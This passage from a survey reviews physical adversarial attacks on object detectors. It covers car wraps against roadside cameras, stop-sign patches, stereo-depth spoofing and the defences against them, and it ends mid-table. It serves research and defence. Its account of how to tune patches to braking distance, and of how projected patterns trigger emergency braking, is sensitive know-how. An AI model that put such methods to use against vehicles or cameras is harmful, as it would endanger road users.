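*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports similar reductions in new digital tests, 73% for roof patterns and 86% for patterns around the car. Its printed results come from Du and colleagues. The scores and frame totals match exactly, and the table's caption credits the earlier paper, so the study does not independently confirm the drop from digital to printed results.

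Woo and Lee suggest that a pattern on the ground fails more easily than one on the roof because small placement errors change its position relative to the car, whereas a roof pattern moves with the car. A pattern on a sign's face has the same advantage because it is also fixed to its target. The comparison with road signs ends there, because a car stays nearly the same size in an overhead camera's image, while a sign grows in the image from a driver's camera as the vehicle approaches.

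Both teams concluded that simulating rain, snow and fog during the search did not help. But in Woo and Lee's own data, simulated weather made the patterns worse at lowering confidence and, in all six comparisons, better at lowering mean average precision.

### The August 2026 car wrap

On 7 August 2026, the security researcher Bill Swearingen showed a 2009 Toyota Yaris wrapped in an adversarial pattern at Def Con, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. The pattern came from his project noRecognition, which uses AI to generate such patterns. He and the media company Donut Media drove the car past a roadside camera made by Flock, whose software reads number plates and identifies vehicles by features such as make and colour. According to Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock’s Cameras Couldn’t Tell*, Swearingen said that the camera recorded the car but the software did not classify it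 as a car.

Cluley (2026), in *An "invisible" car?*, treated this as settled, writing that Swearingen had shown such patterns can prevent cameras from detecting vehicles. Carscoops was more careful, calling it a single test and noting that Donut Media had not yet released its video. Its article mentions no independent check, response from Flock or run with an unwrapped car. If no unwrapped car was tested, the software might have missed the Yaris for some other reason, such as the angle or the light.

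Swearingen says he ran about 31 million tests before the demonstration, but tests on other software cannot replace repeated runs past the camera itself. He also has a financial interest in the result. Fast Company Middle East reports that a fundraising campaign he launched that week had raised more than $40,000 against a $5,000 goal. In the same article, he says he has beaten every model he has tested but is still looking for one pattern that works on many models at once. His difficulty fits the stop sign results, in which attacks transferred unevenly between models.

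## 2018 to 2026: defences and the benchmarks that test them

Most of the attacks described so far were demonstrated in only a few videos, each filmed by the team that designed the pattern. Such videos are of little use for judging a defence, because another team can't repeat the test with the defence switched on. Since 2019, researchers have built shared benchmarks to test defences, and these have also changed researchers' view of how well the attacks work.

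### Photographs of printed patches

Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues published 1,011 photographs of 60 printed patches in *APRICOT* (2019). All the patches are creation attacks, meant to make a detector report one of ten everyday things, such as an apple, a clock or a person. None targets road signs. The team adapted the ShapeShifter code to compute the patches on Faster R-CNN, SSD and RetinaNet (another one-stage detector), and printed them 10 inches (25 cm) wide. Twenty volunteers then photographed them with their phones in public places, at various distances and angles, so the designers could not pick favourable views.

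A patch succeeded if the detector reported the intended object with a score above 0.3, in a box that overlapped the patch. The table shows the success rates on the detector used to compute each patch.

| Detector | Pasted into digital images | Printed and photographed |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% |
| SSD | 23% | 6% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% |

The patches seem to have lost most of their effect when printed, and their smaller size in the photographs explains much of the drop. The digital patches filled 5% to 25% of the image, while a photographed patch typically filled about 2%. Among patches that filled less than 10% of the image, those made for Faster R-CNN worked in 15% of photographs and only 7% of digital images. In the 11 photographs where they filled at least 10%, they worked every time. The main obstacle for this detector was therefore probably the patch's small size in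 the photograph. Small patches for the other two detectors rarely worked, whether printed or digital.

The printed patches had a higher success rate, 20% to 43%, when any reported object counted as a success. But the volunteers took no photographs of harmless prints for comparison. Detectors often labelled the round patches as frisbees or doughnuts, and they might give a plain coloured disc the same labels.

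### Patches rendered onto real signs

Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), in *REAP*, took the opposite approach and added digital patches to photographs of 14,651 real road signs. For each sign, their software finds reference points on the outline and uses them to work out how a flat sticker would look from the camera's position. It then adjusts the sticker to the light on that sign:

P(relit) = α · P + β

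The rendered brightness of a point on the patch is αP + β, where P is its original brightness from 0 to 1, α sets the contrast and β sets the darkest level. On a shaded sign with α = 0.4 and β = 0.1, a white point drops from 1.0 to 0.5 and a black point rises from 0 to 0.1. To choose this formula, the team photographed 44 pairs of real signs, with and without a patch, and compared the photographs with the results of several rendering methods.

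The attacker in this benchmark has white-box access but must compute one patch from five photographs and use it on every sign of a given type. A single 10-by-10-inch patch raised the share of signs that a detector missed or mislabelled by 11 to 18 percentage points, depending on the detector. Two 10-by-20-inch patches raised it by 46 to 54 points. On a 36-inch stop sign, the small patch would cover about 9% of the face and the two large ones about 37%.

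Hingun and colleagues conclude that patch attacks are less effective than researchers had believed. This holds for small patches, but large ones still defeated the detectors on about half the signs or more. The benchmark also restricts the attacker more than an attack on a real sign would. The stop-sign teams computed each pattern for one known sign, and Hingun and colleagues acknowledge that using more than five photographs might have produced stronger patches.

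Their comparison with older digital methods is more informative. They also pasted patches onto drawings of signs, as earlier studies had done, using a simplified version of the benchmark with 11 groups of signs. They counted only signs that the detector found without a patch, so ordinary misses didn't inflate the results. The small patch succeeded on 57% to 89% of the drawings but on only 28% to 39% of the real signs. Lighting explains part of the gap, since leaving out the brightness adjustment raised the success rate by 23 percentage points on the YOLOF detector. Results on the drawings also poorly predicted which types of real sign were easiest to attack. Tests that paste patches onto drawings may therefore give success rates about twice as high as they should be, at least for small stickers.

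### One patch across a whole scene

Each photograph in these two collections shows a sign or patch from a single position, so neither shows where along an approach an attack fails. *AdvScene* tries to fill this gap with software that builds a three-dimensional model of a real place from many photographs, attaches one fixed patch to an object in it, and produces images from any camera position. The result is a map of the distances and angles at which the patch works.

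To check the method, the team attached printed patches to seven objects, including three road signs. They took about 300 photographs of each scene and rendered the same views in the model. The table compares success rates in the photographs, in the model, and in images where software warped a flat copy of the patch to fit the view.

| Distance and angle | Real photographs | Flat copy | AdvScene |
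|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m, under 15° | 63% | 50% | 59% |
| Under 1 m, over 45° | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| 1–3 m, under 15° | 61% | 44% | 64% |
| Over 3 m, under 15° | 25% | 14% | 42% |
| All views | 45% | 52% | 46% |

At steep angles close up, the flat copy predicted success in 60% of views, but the real patch almost never worked. Many attack papers rely on this kind of simulation and may overstate their success for the same reason.

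*AdvScene* reports 99.3% agreement with the photographs, but that figure compares only the overall averages, in which errors at different distances cancel out. Beyond 3 metres, the model overestimated success by about 15 to 17 points, and a car is more than 3 metres from a road sign for nearly the whole approach. The check also used an image classifier rather than a detector.

The larger tests include 28 street scenes with traffic signs, recorded from cars. In these scenes, the team measured how much more often YOLO v8 and RT-DETR, a transformer-based detector, missed a sign with the patch than without it. The effect was strongest near the view used to compute the patch and weakened unevenly on either side of it, because a car passes a roadside sign on one side only. The two detectors also failed at different positions.

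The team then changed the attack method, this time against classifiers. Without EOT, the patches hardly worked outside the original view. Simulated changes in angle, size and position produced most of the improvement, while simulated blur and camera effects did almost nothing by themselves. The total variation penalty, which Eykholt and colleagues had credited with increasing the range of their attack, helped only a little.

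### Training on attacked images

The most direct defence is to train the detector on attacks. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, give the usual definition of adversarial training, which looks for the network settings θ that achieve

min over θ of E[ max over x′ of L(f_θ(x′), y) ]

Here x′ is an altered version of a training image, y is the correct answer, and L is the network's error. The inner step finds the alteration that causes the largest error, and the outer step adjusts the network to give the right answer despite it. In the version that Hingun and colleagues tested, the software places a patch at a random spot in each training image, adjusts the patch in five steps to increase the error, and trains the detector on the result. It starts the next round from the finished patch, so the attacks grow stronger as training continues.

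The table shows the results on the full benchmark, with the ordinary detector first and the adversarially trained one second. DINO is a transformer-based detector.

| | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean average precision, no patch | 73% / 73% | 55% / 55% | 68% / 74% |
| Signs missed, no patch | 4% / 3% | 19% / 21% | 14% / 9% |
| Signs missed, 10 × 10 in patch | 15% / 4% | 34% / 23% | 32% / 2% |
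| Signs missed, 10 × 20 in patch | 22% / 6% | 43% / 27% | 35% / 1% |
| Signs missed, two 10 × 20 in patches | 50% / 14% | 73% / 58% | 63% / 4% |

The training removed nearly all of the effect of small patches and did not reduce accuracy on clean images. The paper's conclusion mentions a loss of about five points, which does not match these results. The protection was much weaker against large patches on YOLOF, which still missed 58% of signs.

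The results for DINO are suspicious because the trained detector missed fewer signs with a patch than without one. Hingun and colleagues suspect that it overfitted to the patches used in training. It may have learned that a patch usually means a sign, which could make it more likely to report a sign when there is only a patch on a bare wall. The team did not test such creation attacks.

The attacks in the table already assume full access to the trained detector. In the version with 11 groups, when the attacker could also compute a separate patch for every photograph, the small patch succeeded on 16% of signs for Faster R-CNN, 28% for YOLOF and 3% for DINO. This attacker is stronger than a real one, because a printed sticker can't change from frame to frame.

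The search still seems to have missed some effective patches. Patches computed on the trained YOLOF fooled the trained Faster R-CNN on 7.0% of signs, while patches computed directly on that Faster R-CNN fooled it on 5.1%, even though an attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without it. The difference is small, but Hingun and colleagues ask for more research before anyone relies on the result.

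Adversarial training makes the detector take longer to train but doesn't slow it down in use, and it produces no alarms, so a carmaker could adopt it more easily than the defences described below.

### Finding a patch and removing it

A printed attack needs a large, bold pattern, so a defender can try to detect the pattern itself. Braunegg and colleagues trained a version of Faster R-CNN to find patches, using ordinary photographs with computed patches pasted in. It found 98% of the printed patches in their collection, with an average precision of 94%.

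A second version, trained on squares and discs of random noise, performed almost identically. The detector had apparently learned to find any brightly coloured, busy shape. This helps against new attacks, but the highest-confidence false alarms came from harmless objects with strong colours and textures, which are common on city streets. Braunegg and colleagues also expected that an attacker who knew about the defence could avoid it by using more natural colours.

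They also tried a method that needs no examples of attacks. A network learns to compress and rebuild small squares of ordinary photographs. It rebuilds an adversarial patch poorly because its training data contained nothing similar, so a large error marks a suspicious area. Leaves and other fine natural textures also caused large errors.

*Segment and Complete* (2021) both finds the patch and removes it. One network marks the pixels that seem to belong to a patch, a second step extends the marked area to a complete patch shape, and the software blanks that area before the detector runs. The second step matters because any strip of the pattern left visible might still affect the detector. To test such methods on printed patches, the researchers added hand-drawn outlines to the APRICOT photographs, which previously had only rectangular boxes.

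Removing adversarial patches from the image can in principle stop attacks that hide objects and attacks that invent them. If a patch on a wall imitates an object, the false object disappears with the patch. If a sticker hides a stop sign, the detector can still recognise the rest of the sign once the sticker is removed. But removal can't help against a poster that covers the sign's whole face, because nothing of the sign remains. Real road signs are also flat, brightly coloured graphics, so the defence could mistake one for a patch and hide it.

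None of these methods is proven to stop a better attack. In 2017, smoothing the image stopped tiny changes but not large printed patterns, and several later patch defences for image classifiers failed once attackers took them into account. These failures led some researchers to look for defences with a mathematical guarantee.

### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate is a proof that no attack of a stated kind can change the result for a particular object. The best-known method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the most common answer. Yan and Yin give the size of the change it can withstand:

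R = (σ / 2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ]

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the two most common answers, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is about 0.64. Turning one pixel from black to white is a change of 1.73 on the same scale, so the guarantee does not cover even a single strongly altered pixel, let alone a sticker. Certificates against patches allow any colours, but only inside a limited area.

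Xiang and Mittal (2021), in *DetectorGuard*, produced the first such certificate for hiding attacks on detectors. Their system runs an ordinary detector next to a second network that estimates, for every part of the image, whether an object is there. Each value in the second network depends on a window of only 33 by 33 pixels, so a small patch can corrupt only a few values. The number corrupted in each direction is at most

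⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉

where p is the width of the patch, r the width of the window and s the distance between neighbouring windows. For a patch 32 pixels wide and windows 8 pixels apart, this gives (32 + 33 − 1) / 8 = 8. At most 64 of the 2,304 values in a 48 by 48 map can then be wrong. If the second network finds an object where the ordinary detector reports none, the system raises an alert.

For a certified object, the system is guaranteed either to detect at least part of it or to raise an alert. This guarantee holds against any single 32-by-32-pixel patch in a 416-by-416-pixel image, about 0.6% of its area, even if the attacker knows everything about the defence.

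The system reduces accuracy on unattacked images only slightly. On KITTI, a set of driving images, average precision with YOLO v4 fell from 93.1% to 92.4%. False alerts are a bigger problem. The system raised one on 1.7% of unattacked KITTI images, which at 30 frames per second would mean about one every two seconds. Xiang and Mittal suggest that a car could hand control back to the driver after an alert, which would be impractical at that rate. The system runs at nearly normal speed on two graphics processors and at about half speed on one.

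### A masking certificate, worked through

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) works without alerts. For each of 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image, the system blanks one side and then the other, producing 120 partly blanked images. Some of them will contain no part of the patch, wherever it is. The system runs an ordinary detector on each one, combines the resulting boxes with those from the original image, and removes duplicates.

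Suppose an image is 620 pixels wide and high, so the lines are 20 pixels apart, and a stop sign fills a square from pixel 200 to pixel 400 in each direction. A patch covering 1% of this image is 62 pixels wide. If it sits near the left edge of the sign, from pixel 210 to 272, blanking everything to the left of the line at 280 removes it and leaves 120 of the sign's 200 columns, or 24,000 of its 40,000 pixels. Assume the detector recognises a stop sign in what remains and draws a box exactly around it.

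This box contains no pixels that the attacker controls, so the attacker can't prevent it. But the attacker might create another box that makes the system discard it as a duplicate. The system discards a box from a blanked image only if a stop-sign box from the original image covers more than 60% of it. The certificate therefore checks the worst case:

(|b| · τ − |b outside the sign|) / |sign| > T

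Here |b| is the area of the box, τ is the 60% limit, and T is the share of the sign that the final box must cover. In the example, the left side is (24,000 × 0.6 − 0) / 40,000 = 0.36. A stop-sign box remains even if the system discards this one, because this box covers 60% of the sign and the box that replaces it must cover at least 36%.

The certificate requires this to work for every possible patch position. The hardest case is a patch in the centre of the sign, from pixel 269 to 331. The nearest lines are at 260 and 340, so each blanked image leaves a strip with only 30% of the sign. If the detector can't recognise a stop sign from any of the four possible strips, the sign gets no certificate, even if nobody has found a patch that hides it.

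The table shows both systems on MS-COCO with the same underlying detector and a square patch covering 1% of the image. Each system is set to find 60% of all objects when there is no attack.

| | Average precision, no attack | Certified, patch far from object | Certified, patch close by | Certified, patch on object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended detector | 70.3% | – | – | – |
| DetectorGuard | 69.6% | 13.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
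| ObjectSeeker | 69.3% | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% |

Xiang and colleagues improved greatly on the earlier system, and their certificate also guarantees the label, which matters for a stop sign. But only the last column applies to a sticker on a sign, and the guarantee there covers fewer than one object in six. Many objects in these images are small enough for the patch to cover them almost completely. The guarantee should hold more often than average for a large, nearby sign.

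The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because the published figures are for T = 0. Any box that touches part of the object satisfies it, even if the box is far larger than the object.

Certification largely fails to cover the stop-sign attacks of 2018. A poster covers the whole sign and leaves nothing to recognise. The stickers by Eykholt and colleagues were two separate bars, whereas the main certificate assumes one patch. Xiang and colleagues tested two patches of 0.5% each on 200 images from another dataset. When the patches could lie on the object, they certified 5.1% of objects, and even then they checked only a sample of the possible positions.

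The 120 extra images make the system slow. The team reached 25 frames per second on fairly small images by running it on eight graphics processors and making other changes. They suggest checking only some of the frames in a live system.

Neither certificate covers creation attacks. ObjectSeeker always keeps the boxes from the original image, so a false stop sign that fools the ordinary detector remains in the output. Xiang and Mittal propose adding a robust classifier to DetectorGuard to check the label of every box, but they offer no proof or test of it. They also accept that a patch that fills its own box may keep a wrong label, since they argue that a patch has no correct label. But for a car, labelling a poster "stop sign" is the error that matters.

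### Comparing frames

Certificates apply to one image at a time, even though a car's camera records video. Xiang and Mittal expect that information from several frames would strengthen a defence, but left this to future work. The majority vote that Lu and colleagues suggested in 2017 uses the same idea.

A simple rule would be to accept a sign only after detecting it in five consecutive frames. If frames were independent, a false sign that appears in 25% of frames would pass any given set of five about 0.1% of the time. One that appears in 98% of frames, as the poster by Zhao and colleagues did at 5 to 10 metres, would pass 90% of the time. The rule stops weak creation attacks but does little against strong ones. At 30 frames per second it delays the response by a sixth of a second, in which a car at 30 miles per hour travels about 2 metres.

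The same rule makes hiding easier, because an attacker has to prevent detection in only one of every five frames. Some commercial cars instead accept and remember a sign after a single detection, which gives unintended protection against hiding but none against a false sign.

### Depth and other sensors

A car can also compare the detector's output with another measurement. In the 2026 test of a printed ShapeShifter sign, the mismatch between the outputs of the object detector and the segmentation model could have exposed the attack. But both models used the same camera, and an attacker could try to fool them together.

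A separate depth measurement is harder to fool with a pattern made for a detector, but its usefulness depends on the object. If a patch hides a pedestrian, a depth sensor can still detect something solid in the road, which is reason enough to brake. Depth can also expose a projected image of a person, but not a false sign on a solid board. It is much less useful for a hidden stop sign, because it shows a flat object at the roadside but not what is printed on it.

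Depth measurements can themselves be wrong. A stereo camera estimates distance by finding the same point in the images from two lenses side by side. The distance is

Z = f · B / d

where f is the focal length in pixels, B is the gap between the lenses and d is how far the point shifts between the two images. With f = 700 and B = 0.12 metres, a shift of 7 pixels means a distance of 12 metres. If the object carries a pattern that repeats every 3 pixels in the image, shifts of 4 and 10 pixels match equally well. The first would put the object at 21 metres and the second at 8.4.

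In *Illusion of Depth* (September 2026), Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues exploited this kind of ambiguity. They traced the weakness to how stereo cameras sample pixels and are calibrated, which can influence the match the software selects. Using simple repeating patterns and no adversarial optimisation, they made one commercial camera place obstacles up to 20 metres too far away or 12 metres too close. Their targets included two standard matching algorithms, three neural networks and a system that combined stereo images with lidar.

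The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes an attack in which the team projected a chequerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, making part of it seem closer than it was. In a real driving test, half a second of the attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used self-driving program. In simulation, the attack worked at speeds up to 40 km/h. Ordinary fences and other regular structures can cause similar errors.

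Bhupathiraju and colleagues found existing defences ineffective and proposed one that uses the similarity scores of competing matches to detect and suppress false depths. Their attack patterns changed how far away an obstacle seemed, whereas stop-sign patterns change what a detector reports. An attacker would have to make both attacks work on the same object to defeat a detector and a stereo check at once.

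## 2023 to 2026: tests on driving systems and commercial cars

A self-driving car can still stop at a stop sign that its detector misses in some frames, because the rest of the system can make up for many of the detector's mistakes. A tracker links detections from one frame to the next, a planner decides where the car should stop, and a controller works the throttle and brakes.

### From a missed frame to a missed stop

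A typical tracker starts to follow an object only after the detector has found it in H consecutive frames, and drops it only after R consecutive misses. Wang and colleagues list these values for three trackers in their 2023 study. Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, uses H = 4 and R = 6. The open-source system Autoware.AI uses H = 3 and R = 5, and a tracker from a research paper uses H = 4 and R = 40.

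These rules make it hard to remove a sign once the tracker has picked it up. Suppose a pattern makes the detector miss the sign in 90% of frames, and the misses are independent. The chance that six given frames are all misses is 0.9⁶, or 53%, but for 40 frames it is only 1.5%. An attacker has better odds of keeping the tracker from picking up the sign at all. If the detector still finds the sign in half the frames, the chance that it finds the sign in all four given frames is 0.5⁴, or 6%.

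The attack also has to work before the car must brake. A car travelling at speed v that slows at a constant rate a needs a distance of

v² / 2a

to stop. With hard braking, at 6 metres per second squared, that is about 10 metres at 25 miles per hour, 15 at 30 and 20 at 35. With gentler braking, at 3.4, it is about 18, 26 and 36 metres. A car that first detects the sign inside this distance cannot stop in time. Very far away, the detector can't find a plain sign either, so a pattern has nothing to hide. Wang and colleagues call the stretch in between the system-critical range.

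### Earlier attacks in a simulated drive

Wang and colleagues tested whether published disappearance attacks could make a complete driving system run a stop sign. They filmed plain and altered signs from the roadside at distances of 4 to 45 metres and used the resulting detection rates in the SVL driving simulator. The simulator supplied the sign's true position as a detection, and the software deleted this detection at random, as often as the real detector had missed the printed sign at that distance. A tracker, Apollo's planner and standard controllers drove the car. A run counted as a violation if the car crossed the stop line.

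The group tested five pairings of attack and detector at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour, with ten runs of each pairing at each speed. The car committed no violation in any of the 150 runs, although the average frame-level success rate of the attacks was as high as 71%. In most cases, the detector missed the sign at distances where this did not prevent the car from stopping in time. At 30 miles per hour, the car has to start braking 15 metres from the sign, and between 15 and 20 metres YOLO v3 still detected the sign bearing Zhao and colleagues' stickers in 90% of frames.

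This zero depends on how hard the car can brake. In a later test at 35 miles per hour, the original attack by Jia and colleagues still caused no violations when the car braked hard. With gentle braking, it caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with Autoware's. The pattern may not have caused all of these violations, because a car braking gently from that speed must start braking 36 metres from the sign, and YOLO v5 detected even a plain sign in only 25% of frames at 35 to 40 metres.

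The results for plain signs are also inconsistent. In one set, the car always stopped for a plain sign at all three speeds. A later set includes only cases in which the car always stopped, but it omits YOLO v2 at 30 and 35 miles per hour and YOLO v3 at 35, which implies that the car did not always stop in those cases. The later set is more plausible because YOLO v2 could not detect a plain sign beyond 20 metres, the distance at which a car travelling at 35 miles per hour has to start braking.

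### A redesign based on braking distance

Wang and colleagues then changed how the attacks simulate distance. Earlier attacks used EOT with every sign size in a chosen range equally likely, but a camera on a moving car does not record all sizes equally often. If L is the width of the real sign, f the focal length and D the distance, the sign's width in the image is

s = L · f / D

A sign that is 40 pixels wide at 30 metres is 80 pixels wide at 15 metres. The car has to drive 73 centimetres for the sign to grow from 40 to 41 pixels, but only 19 centimetres for it to grow from 80 to 81. At constant speed, the camera therefore records about four times as many frames at the smaller size. The number of frames is proportional to 1/s², where s is the sign's width in pixels, and the redesigned attack, SysAdv, samples sign sizes in that proportion.

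It also samples sign sizes only from the system-critical range, because a pattern optimised for every distance may work mainly at the easy ones. An RP2 pattern that the group computed for signs 30 to 416 pixels wide hid the simulated sign in 99% of frames at 4 to 5 metres, but almost never at 10 to 20 metres. A pattern computed for signs 30 to 100 pixels wide hid it in 68% of frames at 10 to 15 metres and 81% at 15 to 20 metres.

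The group printed the redesigned patterns, filmed them and repeated the simulation. The table shows the share of trials in which the car ran the stop sign. With the original attacks, that share was 0% in every case shown.

| Speed | RP2 on YOLO v2 | Jia and colleagues' attack on YOLO v3 | Jia and colleagues' attack on YOLO v5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 100% | 40% | 10% |
| 30 mph | – | 100% | 80% |
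| 35 mph | – | – | 100% |

The average is 72%. The correct size distribution alone reached 20% and the restricted range alone 28%, so the attack needed both. Each figure comes from ten runs, so the 10% is a single violation. The group obtained it only after adding a total variation penalty.

Higher speeds helped the attacker because a faster car has to start braking further from the sign, where these patterns worked best. YOLO v5 missed the redesigned sign in 93% of frames at 20 to 25 metres, but in only 4% at 10 to 15 metres. It missed a plain sign in 1% of frames at 20 to 25 metres, so the pattern caused nearly all the misses at that distance.

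The same changes made Xu and colleagues' adversarial T-shirt more dangerous in simulation. The car hit the pedestrian in 82% of runs with the redesigned shirt and 47% with the original, averaged over three detectors and three speeds. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for signs because software added the patterns to filmed people and the results include no pedestrian in ordinary clothes.

Random deletion is the least realistic part of the simulation. Neighbouring frames on a road look alike, so a detector tends to miss a sign for many frames in a row, and a tracker drops the sign only after such a run. Because the simulation scatters the misses, it may have understated how well moderately successful attacks work. All the attacks were white-box, and the group had not tried them on a real car.

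### A second team's test of the redesigned attack

In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested a patch made with the redesigned method. They attached the printed patch to a stop sign on a private road and drove a vehicle with a camera towards it from 20 metres away. They counted a missed sign, a wrong label or a badly placed box as a failure. An undefended YOLO model worked normally until the camera was 12 metres from the sign. It then failed in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 metres, in all frames between 8 and 4 metres, and in 46% of frames within 4 metres.

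This is almost the reverse of what Wang and colleagues measured, and it is much less threatening. A car at 30 miles per hour would have detected the sign and started to brake before the pattern had any effect. Wu and colleagues suggest that the camera could not record enough of the pattern from further away. The two teams used different cameras and possibly different patterns, so it is unclear which result is more typical. Even so, the redesign does not reliably produce a pattern that works at braking distance.

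The test was part of a study of a defence that generates ten slightly different detectors from random numbers for every frame and combines their results, so an attacker can't know in advance which detectors the pattern has to fool. The defence reduced the average failure rate to 2.5%, but ran at only 5.4 frames per second on the kind of computer that fits in a vehicle. A faster version, which turns on the extra detectors only when a tracked object vanishes for three frames, had a failure rate of 5.8%. The extra detectors could turn on in this test because YOLO could detect the sign from 20 to 12 metres away before losing it. A pattern that hid the sign from the beginning would not turn them on.

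### Four commercial cars

Wang's group then tested commercial cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. It borrowed or rented four models from 2023 and 2024, all from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. Car 1 recognised stop signs, Cars 3 and 4 recognised speed limits, and Car 2 recognised both, which gave five functions to attack. The target was either a stop sign or a 25 mph speed limit sign. The group rebuilt three disappearance attacks, by Eykholt, Zhao and Jia and their colleagues, and computed each on two surrogate models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. It tested each of the 30 combinations of function, attack and surrogate three times.

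The tests took place on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. Each car started about 50 metres from the sign, too far away to detect it, and drove past at 5 miles per hour. The team could not see the detector's output for each frame, so it watched the car's display. An attack succeeded if the display did not show the sign when the driver needed it, which was before passing a stop sign or while passing a speed limit sign. All the cars displayed the plain signs every time.

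The attack failed in every run for 28 of the 30 combinations. RP2 computed on Faster R-CNN and Zhao and colleagues' attack computed on YOLO v5 both hid a stop sign from Car 2 in all three runs. Both attacks failed when the surrogates were swapped, and neither hid a speed limit sign from the same car. Jia and colleagues' attack failed in all ten of its combinations, although its paper had reported the highest transfer rate of the three attacks.

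The overall success rate was 2 in 30, or 6.67%, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the original papers. The two rates measure different things, because the original papers counted frames on academic detectors, while the car tests counted whole approaches. The 6.67% is also an average over all the combinations, not an attacker's chance of success. Someone who knew that the target was Car 2 could have tried all six stop-sign patterns and found two that worked every time.

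Three runs are few for any one combination, since an attack that works half the time will fail all three in one test out of eight. The failures are much stronger evidence when taken together. If each of the 28 unsuccessful combinations worked even 5% of the time, the chance of 84 failures in a row would be about 1%. This assumes the runs were independent, but they were not entirely, because the team used the same print in similar light.

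The low speed probably made the attacks less likely to succeed. A car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 miles per hour, but only 4.5 seconds at 25. The slower car records about five times as many frames, and it might detect the sign in any of them.

The team estimates that its results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. To get this figure, it added up the total sales of five brands, but it tested only one model from each of four of them. Other models of the same brand may use a different camera or detector, so the real share could be much smaller. The team told the manufacturers about the results but did not publicly reveal which car was which, so other researchers can't repeat the test on Car 2.

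Map data can't explain why the attacks failed, because no map would have contained a temporary sign on a car-park roof. On a public road, a car that checked its camera's detections against a map might be even harder to fool.

### Cars that remember a sign

While looking for the cause of the failures, the team discovered that some of the cars kept signs in memory. The team parked each car, displayed a sign at the roadside for one or three seconds, and then hid the sign. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove the car past the spot where the sign had been. Car 2 kept a stop sign on its display until it had passed the spot. Cars 2, 3 and 4 displayed the speed limit on passing the spot, as if the sign were still there. They did so in every run, even when the sign had been visible for one second and hidden for 60. Car 1 did not keep the sign in memory in any run.

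A tracker usually drops an object within three seconds of last detecting it. These three cars instead kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position, a behavior the team calls spatial memorization. This is sensible because a lorry may block the view of a sign that still applies.

Memory makes hiding harder because one brief detection during the approach can defeat the attack. The team considers memory a major reason for the low success rate, but its results only partly support this. Car 1 had no lasting memory and still resisted all six attacks, while the only car that any attack fooled had lasting memory. Poor transfer from the surrogates to the cars' own detectors must account for much of the failure.

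### From frames to whole approaches

The team turned this idea into a formula so that researchers without a fleet of cars could estimate system-level success. Let d be the distance over which the detector can find a plain sign, v the car's speed, and t the shortest detection time that puts a sign into memory. The car covers v · t metres in that time, so the approach contains

m = d / (v · t)

segments, each long enough for the car to memorise the sign. Let fⱼ be the attack's success rate in segment j. A disappearance attack has to succeed in every segment. If the segments are independent, the probabilities multiply:

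system-level hiding = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

A creation attack fails only if it fails in every segment. The chance of failure in segment j is 1 − fⱼ, so

system-level creation = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ)

If the success rate is x in every segment, the formulas become xᵐ for hiding and 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ for creation. With two segments and a rate of 50%, hiding succeeds 25% of the time and creation 75%. With five segments, hiding falls to about 3% and creation rises to about 97%. When the per-segment rates are equal, creation is never harder than hiding, because an attack that succeeds in every segment also succeeds in at least one.

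| Success rate in each of five segments | Hiding a sign | Creating a sign |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.1% | 76% |
| 50% | 3% | 97% |
| 72.6% | 20% | 99.8% |
| 90% | 59% | over 99.9% |

Two of these rows correspond to results from 2018. The outdoor poster by Eykholt and colleagues hid the stop sign from YOLO v2 in 72.6% of frames. Over five segments, it would hide the sign on only about 20% of approaches from a car that remembers the signs it has detected. The group also used wall stickers to create false detections, which appeared in 25% of frames in the weakest video. Over five segments, the same car would have a false detection on about 76% of approaches. Measured by approach instead of by frame, the stickers go from about a third as effective as the poster to nearly four times as effective.

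The comparison is only an illustration. At 25 miles per hour, fitting five segments into the 9 metres of the poster test would require a car that memorises a sign in 0.16 seconds. The calculation also assumes a uniform success rate, but real rates vary with distance. For the same average rate, this variation makes hiding less likely to succeed and creation more likely. For example, an attack that succeeds in every frame of one segment and no frame of the next averages 50%, but at those rates a hiding attack would always fail and a creation attack would always succeed.

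The assumption of independence has the opposite effect. If glare or a good viewing angle helps the attack in one segment, it probably helps in the next one too. At the extreme, all segments succeed or fail together, and the system-level rate equals the frame-level rate. The poster's true system-level rate could therefore be anywhere from 20% to 73%, even with uniform rates.

Both formulas also treat the share of successful frames in a segment as the probability that the whole segment succeeds. If the car remembered a sign after detecting it in a single frame, an attack that hid the sign in 73% of frames would almost never succeed over a 15-frame segment. If the car needed an unbroken second of detections, the same attack would nearly always succeed. The car tests showed that one second is enough but did not establish the minimum, which has a large effect on the result. Over 30 metres at 30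 miles per hour, an attack with a 90% success rate would hide the sign on 79% of approaches if the car needed one second to remember it, and on 39% if it needed a quarter of a second.

### The white-box attacks under the new measure

The team applied the formula to its rebuilt attacks, each on the detector it was designed for. It averaged the results over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour and over memory times from 0.05 to 1 second.

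| Attack and detector | Frames in which the sign was hidden | Estimated system-level success |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLO v2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
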